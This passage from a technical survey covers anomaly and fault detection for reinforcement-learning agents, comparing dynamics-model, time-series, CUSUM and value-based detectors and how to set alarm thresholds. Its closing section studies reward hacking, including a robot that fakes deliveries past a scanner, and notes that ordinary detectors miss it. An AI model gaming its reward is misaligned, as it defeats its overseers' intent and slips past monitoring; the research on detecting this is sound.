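Both methods miss the braking car if they score one speed at a time, but they may catch it if they score transitions. Suppose a Mahalanobis detector takes the speeds before and after braking as its input. If the two speeds are jointly normal, the squared distance splits into two parts, one for how unusual the first speed is and one for the error in predicting the second from the first. With the same mean of 17 and standard deviation of 4 for the speed before braking, the score is 0.75² + 4², or 16.6, and almost all of it comes from the failed braking. So a builder can sometimes get most of the benefit of a dynamics model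 by changing the input to a simpler model. The benefit is limited because the covariance matrix captures only linear relationships, and most robots have contacts, slipping wheels and other nonlinear effects.

### Prediction error and disagreement

A dynamics model can learn such effects. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) built one from a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations. It learns to predict quantiles of the next observation (the values it should fall below 10% of the time, 20% of the time and so on) rather than a single best guess. It can also forecast several steps ahead by using its own predictions as inputs, although the errors then accumulate.

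Haider and colleagues (2023) gave the model the agent's action as well. Their detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), trains several networks on the same transitions. Each network outputs a probability distribution over the next state, and the detector draws K samples from each of the M distributions. In the version that Mittag and colleagues implemented, the anomaly score is the squared distance from the real outcome to the nearest sample:

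score = min over m, k of ‖s′ − ŝ(m, k)‖²

Taking the minimum makes the detector lenient. A ball that hits the edge of a post may bounce left or right, and the detector treats either outcome as normal if some samples went that way. For the braking car, the highest of 50 sampled predictions would typically be about 18.45 metres per second, so the score is (18.8 − 18.45)², or 0.12. After normal braking, the closest sample is usually within a few hundredths of a metre per second of the true speed, so the score is close to zero.

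According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM and the recurrent model were about equally good on Danesh and Fern's own tests, but PEDM did much better on the newer tests that alter gravity, body mass or the force of the agent's actions.

An ensemble supplies a second signal, the disagreement among its members:

score = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝ(m) − s̄‖², where s̄ is the average prediction

Disagreement indicates that the agent is somewhere the models know little about, while prediction error indicates that the world has not behaved as expected. Disagreement doesn't use the outcome, so it can reveal unfamiliar conditions before the agent acts. Suppose five models predict speeds of 17.9, 18, 18, 18 and 18.1 after the car brakes from 20. All five learned from plenty of braking at that speed, so their disagreement is only 0.004, and it stays at 0.004 if the brakes fail. If the car brakes from 45, a speed missing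 from the recordings, they might predict 40, 42, 43, 44 and 46, with a disagreement of 4. Sedlmeier and colleagues describe an earlier detector that took uncertainty from the agent's own value estimates, but this works only for agents that learn such estimates and choose actions from them.

The newest work on dynamics models has an unusual result. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed an idea from the physics of irreversible processes. Their detector, ACTI, has a forward model q_f, which predicts the next state, and a reverse model q_r, which works back from the next state to the previous one. It compares how well each of them fits the transition:

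i = log q_f(s′ | s, a) − log q_r(s | s′, a)

Some normal transitions, such as a foot striking the ground, may be hard to predict in either direction. Mittag and colleagues hoped that subtracting one fit from the other would cancel this difficulty and leave only the anomaly. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations i is from its usual value at that point in an episode and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

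ACTI had the highest average AUROC of fifteen detectors, at 0.958, across six simulated environments with ten separately trained policies in each. It took 1.7 microseconds to score a transition, compared with 222 for PEDM. But when Mittag and colleagues removed the reverse model and left the rest unchanged, the AUROC didn't change significantly and the alarms came sooner. They recommend the simpler, forward-only detector.

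In their component tests at a medium fault severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.040, and adjusting for the point in the episode raised it by 0.009. Giving the models the agent's action raised it by 0.010 and shortened the detection delay by 6 steps, which is surprisingly little given the braking example. One likely reason is that a fixed policy tends to take the same action in the same state, so a model can partly infer the action from the state. Knowing the action would help more with a car that sometimes brakes at 20 metres per second and sometimes doesn't. The comparison covers only the four kinds of fault that qualified for testing in all six environments.

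A dynamics model can also fail to detect unfamiliar territory if every transition there is still predictable. For example, a robot that drives out through an open gate onto smooth tarmac will roll just as it did indoors. Mittag and colleagues added a score for unusual combinations of state and action to cover such cases. It gave no discernible benefit, but that may be only because the four faults they used rarely create this situation.

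### Patterns across several steps

One-step predictions also struggle with persistent errors, such as those from a smudged lens. Nasvytis and colleagues tested this with artificial noise. Each episode began with independent noise at every step. At a random moment the noise became correlated over time:

Y_t = φY_{t−1} + ε_t, with φ = 0.95 in their illustrations

In a second version, each value depended on the value two steps earlier. The noise level stayed constant, so a detector couldn't succeed just by detecting an increase in noise.

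Their own detector, DEXTER, treats each reading in the state as a separate time series. It computes 794 statistics from the last ten values of each series, including the minimum, the number of peaks, the correlation between successive values and the strength of various frequencies. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. This method repeatedly splits the recorded examples at random values of random features, and gives a high anomaly score to a case that is alone after a few splits. DEXTER has one forest for each reading and averages their scores.

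The ranges below are AUROCs from their experiments. In Cartpole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Reacher it moves a jointed arm to a target.

| What changes | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| A signal of pure noise becomes correlated | 0.50–0.51 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Noise in Cartpole's observations becomes correlated | 0.51–0.62 | 0.81–0.93 |
| Noise in Reacher's observations becomes correlated from step to step | 0.81–0.87 | 0.67–0.97 |
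| Noise in Reacher's observations becomes correlated at every second step | 0.50–0.51 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Noise in Reacher's true state becomes correlated | 0.50–0.55 | 0.51–0.70 |
| Minor faults in Cartpole's forces, actions or body | 0.59–0.82 | 0.72–0.76 |
| Severe faults of the same kinds | 0.90–1.00 | 0.55–0.71 |

DEXTER clearly detects patterns that PEDM misses, although neither is much use when correlated noise disturbs the arm's true state. But PEDM is far better at detecting severe faults.

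Nasvytis and colleagues say they expected this because DEXTER needs a whole window of readings. That would explain a slow response, but it doesn't explain why DEXTER scored lower on the severe fault than on the minor one in nine of the ten pairs they tested, when a bigger fault should be easier to detect. Until someone explains this pattern, relying on DEXTER alone would be unwise. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

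Most of the 794 statistics may be unnecessary. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the isolation forests but gave them just two features per reading. One is the mean of the window. The other is the similarity between the latest value and the earlier ones:

k = s × exp(−d / σ²), where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each earlier value in the window

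The constants s and σ set the scale. Aljaafari and colleagues report that their detector uses about 600 times less computation than DEXTER and is, on average, about 5 percentage points more accurate than strong earlier detectors.

A short calculation shows why two features can be enough. In a window of ten values of independent noise with variance v, each squared difference averages 2v, so d averages 18v. If the noise becomes correlated with φ = 0.95 at the same variance, neighbouring values move together and d falls to about 4v. The similarity feature responds directly to the change that Nasvytis and colleagues built into their tests. It is less clear whether two features would also suffice for faults that nobody designed.

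Aljaafari and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Prashant and colleagues (2025), who learn the probability of each transition with an ensemble of generative networks. Prashant and colleagues add conformal prediction, a calibration technique with a statistical guarantee. This method requires training and calibrating the networks, and the detector works less well if they model the transitions badly.

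Neither DEXTER nor DEEDEE uses the agent's actions, so weak brakes would be hard to distinguish from gentle braking with either detector. Both also process each reading separately, so they can miss a fault that appears only in the relation between two readings, such as a speedometer that no longer matches the change in position.

### Adding up small errors

A window of ten steps is too short for wear that develops over hundreds. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from 1954 that keeps a running total of small deviations:

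g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

Here e is any signal that should rise with the fault, such as a prediction error, ν is its normal average, and k is a small allowance subtracted from the total at each step. Normally the total keeps falling back to zero. If the average of e rises by more than k and stays there, the total climbs until it crosses the threshold.

Suppose the car's brakes are wearing down, and after each braking step it is on average 0.1 metres per second, or half a standard deviation, faster than predicted. An alarm triggered by a single error above three standard deviations would take about 160 braking steps to go off. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 and a threshold of 8, both in standard deviations, would take about 29. Both have nearly the same false alarm rate, roughly one in 740 braking steps.

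The same rule can also be applied to signals other than prediction errors. Nasvytis and colleagues applied it, without the allowance k, to DEXTER's anomaly scores. On the pure-noise signal, this combination raised an alarm after 20 steps on average when the noise became correlated from one step to the next. With PEDM's scores, the rule raised no alarm within the 200-step episodes.

Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to be the best detector for a gradual change in the lander's motion, but PEDM did better, even though it scores each step separately. CUSUM adds up deviations, which helps when the signal responds to the fault and otherwise stays level. If the signal also rises during normal operation, for instance each time the lander nears the ground, the total grows even when there is no fault.

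### Reward, value and progress

Reinforcement learning provides signals that an ordinary monitoring system lacks, most obviously the reward. Greenberg and Mannor (2021) developed a test for falling reward. Zhang and colleagues describe the test as applicable to drift in any episodic signal.

The simplest test of this kind compares recent returns with earlier ones. Suppose an agent normally averages 230 points per episode, with a standard deviation of 40, and its last 16 episodes average 205. The standard error of a 16-episode average is 40/√16, or 10, so the recent average is 2.5 standard errors below normal. The test compares whole episodes because rewards within an episode depend on each other, and treating them as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

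Such a test ignores harmless novelties like a repainted wall, since they don't lower the agent's reward. But 16 episodes is a long time to drive with bad brakes, and the test can't be used on the many deployed agents that receive no reward. It would also miss an agent that games its reward, because that agent's reward would rise.

Another signal reverses the usual question about value. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward that the agent can expect from there onwards. Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020), in *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a function to estimate what the agent should already have accumulated on the way there. The reverse return adds up the past:

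Ḡ_t = R_t + γ(S_{t−1}) Ḡ_{t−1}

Their example is a tiny drone that moves among four locations, one of which is a charging station. R is the battery charge used in the last move. The factor γ is 0 at the charging station and 1 elsewhere, so the running total restarts after each charge. Once the drone has learned how much charge it should have used by the time it reaches each location, its owner can return after three weeks, read one number and judge whether the drone has been working properly. The drone has to store only the running total, which suits a device with too little memory for a log.

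They turned this into a score by learning the distribution of the reverse return for each location and computing the probability of a value more than 1 unit away from the observed one. In the drone simulation, the score rose when the navigation began to favour the wrong direction and when a faulty engine used extra charge on half of the moves.

The paper calls this score the probability of an anomaly, which is misleading. If normal battery use has a standard deviation of 10 units, at most 8% of the probability mass lies within 1 unit of even an average reading, so its "probability of an anomaly" is at least 92%. Something similar happened on the Reacher arm, where rewards varied a lot and the score was above 0.8. The paper acknowledges that this makes false alarms more likely. It also acknowledges that simple heuristics outperform the method in the domains tested, and presents the method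 as a proof of concept. The idea makes most sense where inspections are rare and memory is scarce.

*OIL-AD* derives its signals only from recorded behaviour. It first trains a network to imitate normal agents by predicting each action they took from the sequence of states so far. It uses the network's scores for the possible actions, before they are converted into probabilities, as estimates of each action's value, or Q-values. It then averages these Q-values, weighted by the action probabilities, to get the value of the state.

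Two features come out of this for each stretch of a trajectory:

- Action optimality measures the gap between the Q-values of the actions taken and those of the best actions available. It is 0 for ideal behaviour and negative otherwise.
- Sequential association is the rank correlation between the value of the state and time. It is 1 if the value rises at every step.

The second feature is based on the assumption that an agent doing its job gets steadily closer to its reward. For example, the value of the warehouse robot's state rises as it nears the loading door, because the reward for the delivery is discounted less. The paper proves that value rises whenever the next reward is no larger than a weighted average of the rewards after it. This condition holds for an agent that receives a fixed penalty at each step until it reaches its destination. If a robot delivers parcels all day, the value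 drops after each delivery, so someone would have to split its record into separate trips to meet the condition.

A second training objective pushes state values to rise along normal trajectories. Imitation alone can't determine how valuable one state is compared with another, because adding the same amount to all the scores in one state leaves the action probabilities unchanged. The second objective must determine these relative values, so the resulting "value" is closer to a learned measure of progress than to a forecast of reward.

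The experiments used lander trajectories, taxi trips in the Chinese city of Chengdu and ship movements in the Bass Strait. One set of anomalies came from a different policy, such as a taxi taking a long detour. The other came from disturbed trajectories, with random actions or noise added. The scores are F1 percentages, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of anomalies detected:

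| Data | Anomaly | OIL-AD | Best of the other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Different policy | 99.8 | 96.4 |
| Lander | Disturbed | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Taxis | Different policy | 80.4 | 65.2 |
| Taxis | Disturbed | 80.4 | 45.6 |
| Ships | Different policy | 39.6 | 31.3 |
| Ships | Disturbed | 45.5 | 23.7 |

The two features seem to account for most of OIL-AD's performance. A simple statistical detector scored 7.1 on the lander's different-policy anomalies, but 97.7 when given OIL-AD's features as input. Both training objectives also contributed, since the average score across all six tests was 74.0 with both, 57.6 with imitation alone and 35.9 with rising values alone.

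For ships, however, only 29% of the alarms for artificial detours were correct, even though each detour replaced 60% of the route and was two degrees (about 220 kilometres in latitude) longer than the stretch it replaced. Normal ships have many destinations and no roads to follow, so a detour for one ship can be a direct route for another. All the detectors were also tuned for the best F1 score, which requires labelled anomalies that a real operator may not have.

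### Matching the signal to the fault

A builder who knows which faults are likely can choose a detector that catches them well. Otherwise, it may help to use two detectors that miss different faults, though this raises more false alarms. The first seven rows of the table below are based on the best detector for each fault in the lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues. The other rows are less certain because they are based on the smaller experiments and the reasoning above.

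| Fault | Signal likely to show it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, missing or shuffled sensor readings | Time-series features | The readings in a window become jagged, drop to zero or lose their usual order |
| Sudden shift in the readings | Density | The new readings lie outside the recorded range |
| Stuck actuator | Density | Repeating a wrong action soon takes the agent into states it seldom visits |
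| Changed mass, friction or braking power | Prediction error of a dynamics model | Each state looks ordinary but does not follow from the last state and action |
| Gradual wear | Prediction error, preferably averaged or added up | Each error is small, but the errors persist |
| Delayed readings | Prediction error, though the signal is weak | Every reading is genuine but does not fit the latest action |
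| Fault that appears only with one action | Prediction error, though the signal is weak | Normal steps with other actions dilute the evidence |
| Small, persistent sensor error, such as a smudged lens | Time-series features, with a cumulative sum | The evidence is in the sequence of errors and not in any one of them |
| Unfamiliar place where the physics is unchanged | Density or ensemble disagreement | Prediction error can stay low because the agent moves as usual |
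| Wrong route or destination | Action optimality and sequential association | Each movement is possible, but the agent makes no progress towards the normal goal |
| Excess battery use between rare inspections | Reverse value function | One stored total summarises everything since the last charge |
| Any fault that lowers performance, if rewards are available | Test for falling reward | The test needs no model of the fault, but it takes several episodes |

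## Testing a detector and setting its alarm threshold

After building a detector, developers still have to measure how well it separates faulty from normal running, then choose the score at which it raises an alarm. A detector can rank faulty steps above normal ones very well and still raise its alarms too late. This happened in OOD-RL-Bench, the moon-lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, where the detector with the best ranking was also the slowest to raise an alarm.

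### The test procedure

A fair test uses three separate sets of normal episodes: one to fit the detector, one to set its threshold and one to measure its false alarms. A dynamics model predicts the transitions it trained on better than new ones, so a threshold based on its errors on those transitions would be too low and would cause too many false alarms.

The tester also needs faulty episodes. These are easy to make by editing recordings of normal episodes, unless the fault changes where the agent goes. If an engine sticks, the lander drifts off course and every later state is different. Editing only the actions in an old recording would show the lander firing the wrong engine and still landing normally. Mittag and colleagues therefore injected engine and motion faults while the policy was flying, and edited recordings only for sensor faults.

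Editing the record gives every detector identical data, but it leaves out the policy's reaction. In the benchmark, the lander flies normally and only the record is out of date. A policy that received old readings would steer badly and might soon reach strange states, which would make the fault easier to notice. The best AUROC for delayed readings, 0.697, may therefore underestimate how well a detector would catch a delay that also affects the policy. Nasvytis and colleagues avoided this problem by adding noise to the observations the agent acts on.

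The tester must also decide which normal scores to compare with the faulty ones. Anomaly scores can drift even in a healthy episode, so scores from the same episode before the fault may be a poor baseline. Mittag and colleagues instead ran each episode twice from the same random seed, once with the fault and once without. The fault always began at step 166 of 500, and they compared the two runs' scores from that step onwards.

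They then reported ranking, false alarms and delay separately. To measure false alarms, they set the threshold just low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps and counted the normal steps that also crossed it. They measured delay at each detector's own threshold.

### What OOD-RL-Bench found

After fitting the eight detectors, Mittag and colleagues tested each on 20 episodes per fault, all flown by one policy with an average return of about 230. The one detector not described so far, Lyapunov divergence, measures how quickly a trajectory moves away from recorded trajectories that began close to it. The table gives averages over the nine faults:

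| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay in steps (maximum 334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM (probabilistic dynamics ensemble) | 0.874 | 38% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 261.6 |
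| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 145.5 |

PEDM was slow to raise alarms because of its threshold. Most of the detectors set theirs at a high percentile of their normal scores, but PEDM used the largest score from any held-out normal transition. If normal prediction errors were nearly always below 0.05 but one hard landing produced an error of 2, the threshold would be 2. A fault that raised every error to 0.5 would then give an almost perfect AUROC, since 0.5 is higher than nearly all normal errors, but it would never raise an alarm because 0.5 is below the threshold.

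The delays therefore reflect the threshold rules as much as the detectors. Mittag and colleagues don't report how often each detector raised a false alarm at the threshold that produced its delay, so some detectors may have been faster only because their thresholds were lower. A fairer comparison would set each threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on normal episodes and then measure the delays.

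Missed faults are also hard to see in the averages, because an episode without an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps. A detector that raises an alarm after 20 steps in half of the episodes and never in the other half has a mean delay of 177 steps, though no episode has a delay close to that. Reporting the share of faults detected and the typical delay for those faults would be more useful.

The results for individual faults vary much more than the averages:

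| Fault | Best-ranking detector | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay | Shortest delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Missing readings | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shuffled readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
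| Scaled motion | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297.3 | 26.9 |
| Stuck engine control | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Gradual change in motion | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326.1 | 81.3 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 322.8 | 72.6 |
| Altered motion under the main engine only | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334.0 | 145.9 |

For the hardest fault, in the last row, PEDM had the best ranking but raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes. CUSUM had the shortest delay, 145.9 steps, but its AUROC on this fault was 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so its alarms were probably not a response to the fault. A detector that raises alarms at random will eventually raise one after the fault begins, and the delay measure counts that alarm as a detection.

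A detector can have a good AUROC and still have a poor false-positive rate. For the stuck engine control, the AUROC was 0.919, but catching 95% of the faulty steps meant raising alarms on half of the normal ones. This measure is somewhat strict for a lasting fault, because an operator needs only one prompt alarm, and the first few steps after an engine sticks may look almost normal.

The scaled-motion fault multiplies every change in the lander's state by a constant. PEDM, the best detector for this fault, had trouble only with the weaker versions. Its AUROC was 0.927 at a multiplier of 2.2, the setting used in the table, but 0.608 at 1.15. A tester can make almost any detector look good by choosing drastic faults, so results over a range of severities are much more informative than a single figure.

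Mittag and colleagues tested only one vehicle, and they present these results as a demonstration of their framework, not as a general ranking of detectors. Even on the same lander, PEDM scored much lower in another test. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) changed the lander's gravity, wind and turbulence or disturbed its actions, and PEDM's AUROC was 0.648. They drew the new gravity from a range of −0.1 to −12, which includes the training value of −10, so some "anomalous" episodes may have been nearly normal.

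### Scores that rise with time

Suppose a detector ignores the lander and returns as its score the number of steps since the start of the episode. It has a perfect AUROC of 1 if the tester compares scores before the fault with scores after it, but an AUROC of 0.5 if the tester compares a faulty run with a healthy one at the same time steps.

The Lyapunov detector behaved much like this clock. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared scores before and after the fault, but 0.539 when they compared scores at the same time steps. They confirmed the cause by labelling every step from 166 onwards in healthy episodes as faulty. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.812 on these labels, although the episodes contained no fault.

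Several other detectors had the same problem to a lesser degree. PEDM's score fell from 0.935 to 0.874 with the matched comparison. The bias can also go the other way. Kernel density scored only 0.376 on the nonexistent fault, which means its anomaly scores tend to fall as a healthy episode goes on, so a before-and-after comparison would make it look worse than it is.

Starting the fault at a random moment, as Nasvytis and colleagues did, reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because late steps are still more likely to be faulty than early ones.

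Even when their time steps are matched, the two runs can differ in other ways. A healthy lander may be on the ground while the faulty one is still in the air, and a detector can get a high AUROC just by responding to the lander's position, as kernel density did with the stuck engine control. Such an alarm is still useful, but a technician couldn't tell from it that the engine is at fault.

### How many alarms are real

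Suppose a robot runs for 10,000 steps, of which 10 are anomalous. Its detector catches 95% of anomalous steps and has a false-positive rate of 1%:

true alarms = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alarms = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

share of alarms that are real = 9.5 / (9.5 + 99.9) = 8.7%

So only about 9% of the alarms are real. Catching all ten anomalous steps would raise that share only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

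*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates what share of a computer security detector's alarms would be real on a small network. The network writes a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusive record, it needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70% makes much less difference. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, it reduces the share of real alarms from two-thirds to 58%.

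This problem tends to be harder to see in benchmarks because they contain so many anomalies. In the matched comparison of OOD-RL-Bench, half of the scores come from anomalous steps. When PEDM's threshold is set to detect 95% of anomalies on scaled motion, its false-positive rate is 17%, so 85% of its alarms in the benchmark would be real. With the same rates but only 10 anomalous steps in 10,000, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. AUROC is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common anomalies are.

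Repeated testing is a further problem. A detector that scores every step has a new chance of a false alarm each time. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step and independent steps, the probability of at least one false alarm in a normal 500-step episode is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%

To keep this probability at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.01%, or one step in 10,000.

Real scores, however, are not independent. If a robot crosses a bumpy patch of floor, its prediction error may stay high for ten steps in a row. If false alarms always came in runs of ten, the same 0.1% false-positive rate per step would cause alarms in only about 5% of episodes. The per-step rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a robot will stop for no reason, and it is better to measure false alarms per episode directly.

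### Setting the threshold

The simplest rule is to sort the scores of held-out normal steps and set the threshold at a high percentile, such as the 99.9th. This controls the false-alarm rate per step, so it does not solve the problem of repeated testing. The threshold also depends on very few scores. Thirty episodes of 500 steps contain 15,000 scores, of which 15 lie above the 99.9th percentile, and all 15 might come from a single rough landing.

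Taking the percentile over episodes solves the repeated-testing problem. The builder records the highest score in each normal episode and sets the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of these maxima. About 5% of normal episodes should then raise an alarm, regardless of how their scores cluster in time.

Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold for their cumulative-sum detector this way, aiming for false alarms in 1% of normal episodes. In their published algorithm, however, the running total can fall below zero during calibration, but in use it resets to zero whenever it would become negative. The total in use is therefore never lower than the one in calibration, and it may cross the threshold in more than 1% of normal episodes.

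PEDM uses a stricter rule, setting the threshold at the highest score seen in normal episodes. With n such episodes, the next normal episode of the same kind has at most a 1 in n + 1 chance of raising an alarm. That limit is 4.8% with 20 episodes and 0.5% with 200, so it depends on how much data was collected and not on a false-alarm rate the builder chose. Collecting more normal data can raise the threshold but never lower it, and a higher threshold makes the detector slower.

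Conformal calibration lets the builder choose the rate. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, applied it to robots that had learned by imitating demonstrations. It works as follows:

1. Record M successful episodes that played no part in fitting the detector.
2. Take the highest score in each.
3. Choose δ, the largest acceptable share of normal episodes with a false alarm.
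4. Sort the M maxima and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

This reasoning works for any distribution of scores. If the new episode comes from the same source as the M recorded ones, its maximum is equally likely to have any rank among all M + 1 maxima. With 50 episodes and δ = 5%, k is 49. The new episode raises an alarm only if its maximum ranks 50th or 51st out of 51, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%.

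With 10 episodes and δ = 5%, however, k is 11 and there are only 10 scores, so no finite threshold can give the guarantee. The lowest δ that 10 episodes can support is 1/11, or about 9%. Römer and colleagues had only 10 episodes for each of their two real-world tasks and averaged their results over ten values of δ, from 1% to 10%. With a single constant threshold, the formula gives a finite threshold on those tasks only when δ is 10%.

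A constant threshold also has to be high enough for the noisiest moment of a normal episode, which makes the detector less sensitive during the quiet ones. The usual remedy is a threshold that follows the normal course of the scores:

threshold at step t = μ(t) + k × s(t)

Here μ(t) is the average normal score at step t, and s(t) scales the deviation allowed at that step. The builder estimates μ(t) from one part of the calibration episodes. For each episode in the other part, the builder divides the deviation from μ(t) by s(t) at every step and keeps the largest result. The builder then sets k to a high quantile of these values. The guarantee still covers the whole episode because each episode contributes only its largest deviation.

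Römer and colleagues compared both rules with a simpler one that sets each step's threshold separately and has no guarantee for the whole episode. The figures are averages over five tasks:

| Threshold | Failures detected | Successful episodes with a false alarm | Time of alarm, as a share of the longest allowed episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, conformal | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Varying with time, conformal | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
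| Separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |

Setting a separate threshold for each step detected more failures, and sooner, but raised false alarms in more than a third of the successful episodes. Römer and colleagues used this rule for their main results because it scored best on their combined measure of accuracy and speed. Someone running a robot among people might agree with that choice, but it means the main results come from a version of the detector without the guarantee.

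### What the guarantee covers

Even the two conformal thresholds had false-alarm rates of 13% and 16%, above the highest target of 10%. These rates are consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which covers only successful episodes in the original conditions. Most of the test episodes had deliberately changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size. Römer and colleagues also used the same episodes to train and calibrate the detector, and they acknowledge that this means the proof doesn't strictly hold.

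The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the calibration episodes and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets thresholds for a two-armed robot from the highest smoothed score in each episode. It lists sensor drift, worn hardware, changed surroundings and different operator behaviour as ways a robot in service violates this condition. The paper recommends recalibrating the detector during long deployments, though the detector could then stop flagging the wear.

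New tasks also violate the condition. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tests a detector on tasks that were unavailable during calibration and notes that the false-alarm guarantee depends on exchangeability. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states the bound only for episodes up to a fixed maximum length. A longer episode gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

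The rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have collected. In the example with 50 episodes, the average is 3.9%, but a set could happen to have unusually low scores and give a threshold that is too low. If the scores vary continuously, about 28% of 50-episode sets would give a true false-alarm rate above 5%, and about 3% would give one above 10%. With more episodes, the true rate varies less from set to set.

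Small shortcuts can also break the bound. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the ordinary quantile of its calibration episodes, without the correction from M to M + 1, so it describes its error level as approximate. With 50 episodes and δ = 5%, the ordinary quantile is the 48th smallest score instead of the 49th, and the average false-alarm rate is 5.9%. The difference is small here but grows as the number of episodes falls.

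Conformal calibration on normal data does not limit how many failures a detector misses. Even a detector that returned random numbers would satisfy the guarantee. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) explains that bounding the miss rate requires either examples of failures or assumptions about what they look like. Calibration on normal data also does not limit false alarms in unfamiliar conditions that the robot handles successfully. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) has a similar limit, since its guarantee for single transitions in a learned world model applies only to transitions like those in the training data.

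### A claimed guarantee of detection

Prashant and colleagues claim to guarantee a detection rate of 1 − δ for any δ the user picks, although the other papers say such a guarantee is unavailable. Their detector has five networks, each of which learns to reconstruct the next state from a compressed code and the current state. Rare or unfamiliar transitions should give large reconstruction errors. The policy is fixed, so the networks don't need the action as a separate input.

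The detector is calibrated by running the agent in its training environment and collecting the errors of all five networks. The threshold is the value below which a share δ of these normal errors lies. The detector raises an alarm only when the errors of all five networks are at or above the threshold.

With δ = 5%, this threshold is so low that only 5% of normal errors fall below it, and a single network would raise an alarm on about 95% of normal steps. Requiring all five networks to agree helps a little, but at least 75% of normal steps still raise an alarm, because the chance that at least one network's error falls below the threshold is at most 5 × 5%, or 25%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate also makes the false-positive rate high, and they offer the ensemble as a way to reduce false positives.

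The claimed detection rate also assumes that anomalous errors are generally at least as large as normal errors. Calibration can't check this, because the normal errors determine how many normal steps lie above the threshold but contain no information about anomalous steps. If the assumption holds, a single network will detect at least 95% of anomalies. It fails for an anomaly that makes the next state easier to reconstruct, such as a robot that has stopped moving. Requiring five networks to agree lowers the guaranteed detection rate to 75% in the worst case, since any one of them can block a correct alarm.

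Prashant and colleagues also assume that the calibration set is large and representative. This is a demanding requirement because their errors come from consecutive steps, which resemble each other. Ten thousand steps from twenty episodes contain much less independent evidence than ten thousand separate trials.

A user could instead set δ to 95%. At most about 5% of normal steps would then raise a false alarm, which is a sensible limit, but the guaranteed detection rate would be only 5%.

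In experiments with 1,000 normal and 1,000 altered episodes in each of four simulated environments, the detector's AUROC for altered environments ranged from 0.733 to 0.814, higher than PEDM's in all four. These figures are evidence that the reconstruction error is a useful signal, but they can't test the guarantee, because AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold. A direct test would fix δ in advance and count the alarms raised on anomalous steps and on normal steps.

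## Detecting agents that game their reward

The detectors described so far treat an agent's usual behaviour as normal, so they don't work when that behaviour is the problem. The warehouse robot that carries one parcel back and forth past the scanner does so skilfully, in a familiar building and with sound motors, so these detectors would not flag it.

The definition of normal behavior therefore has to come from outside the agent's own record. Researchers have taken it from a trusted policy, from the trajectories of other agents, and from a description of the task's intended goal. But a trusted policy may be worse than the one under test, other agents may cheat in the same way, and a task description can omit the same thing the reward did.

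### Nine flawed rewards

Work on this problem largely goes back to Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They first needed agents that game their rewards, so they wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic with a few self-driving cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured the true reward separately.

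Some of the proxies include the right goals but weight them wrongly, for example by penalizing lane changes too little. Others replace a goal with a different measure of roughly the same thing, such as average speed in place of commuting time. One of the traffic proxies measures speed only near the point where cars merge.

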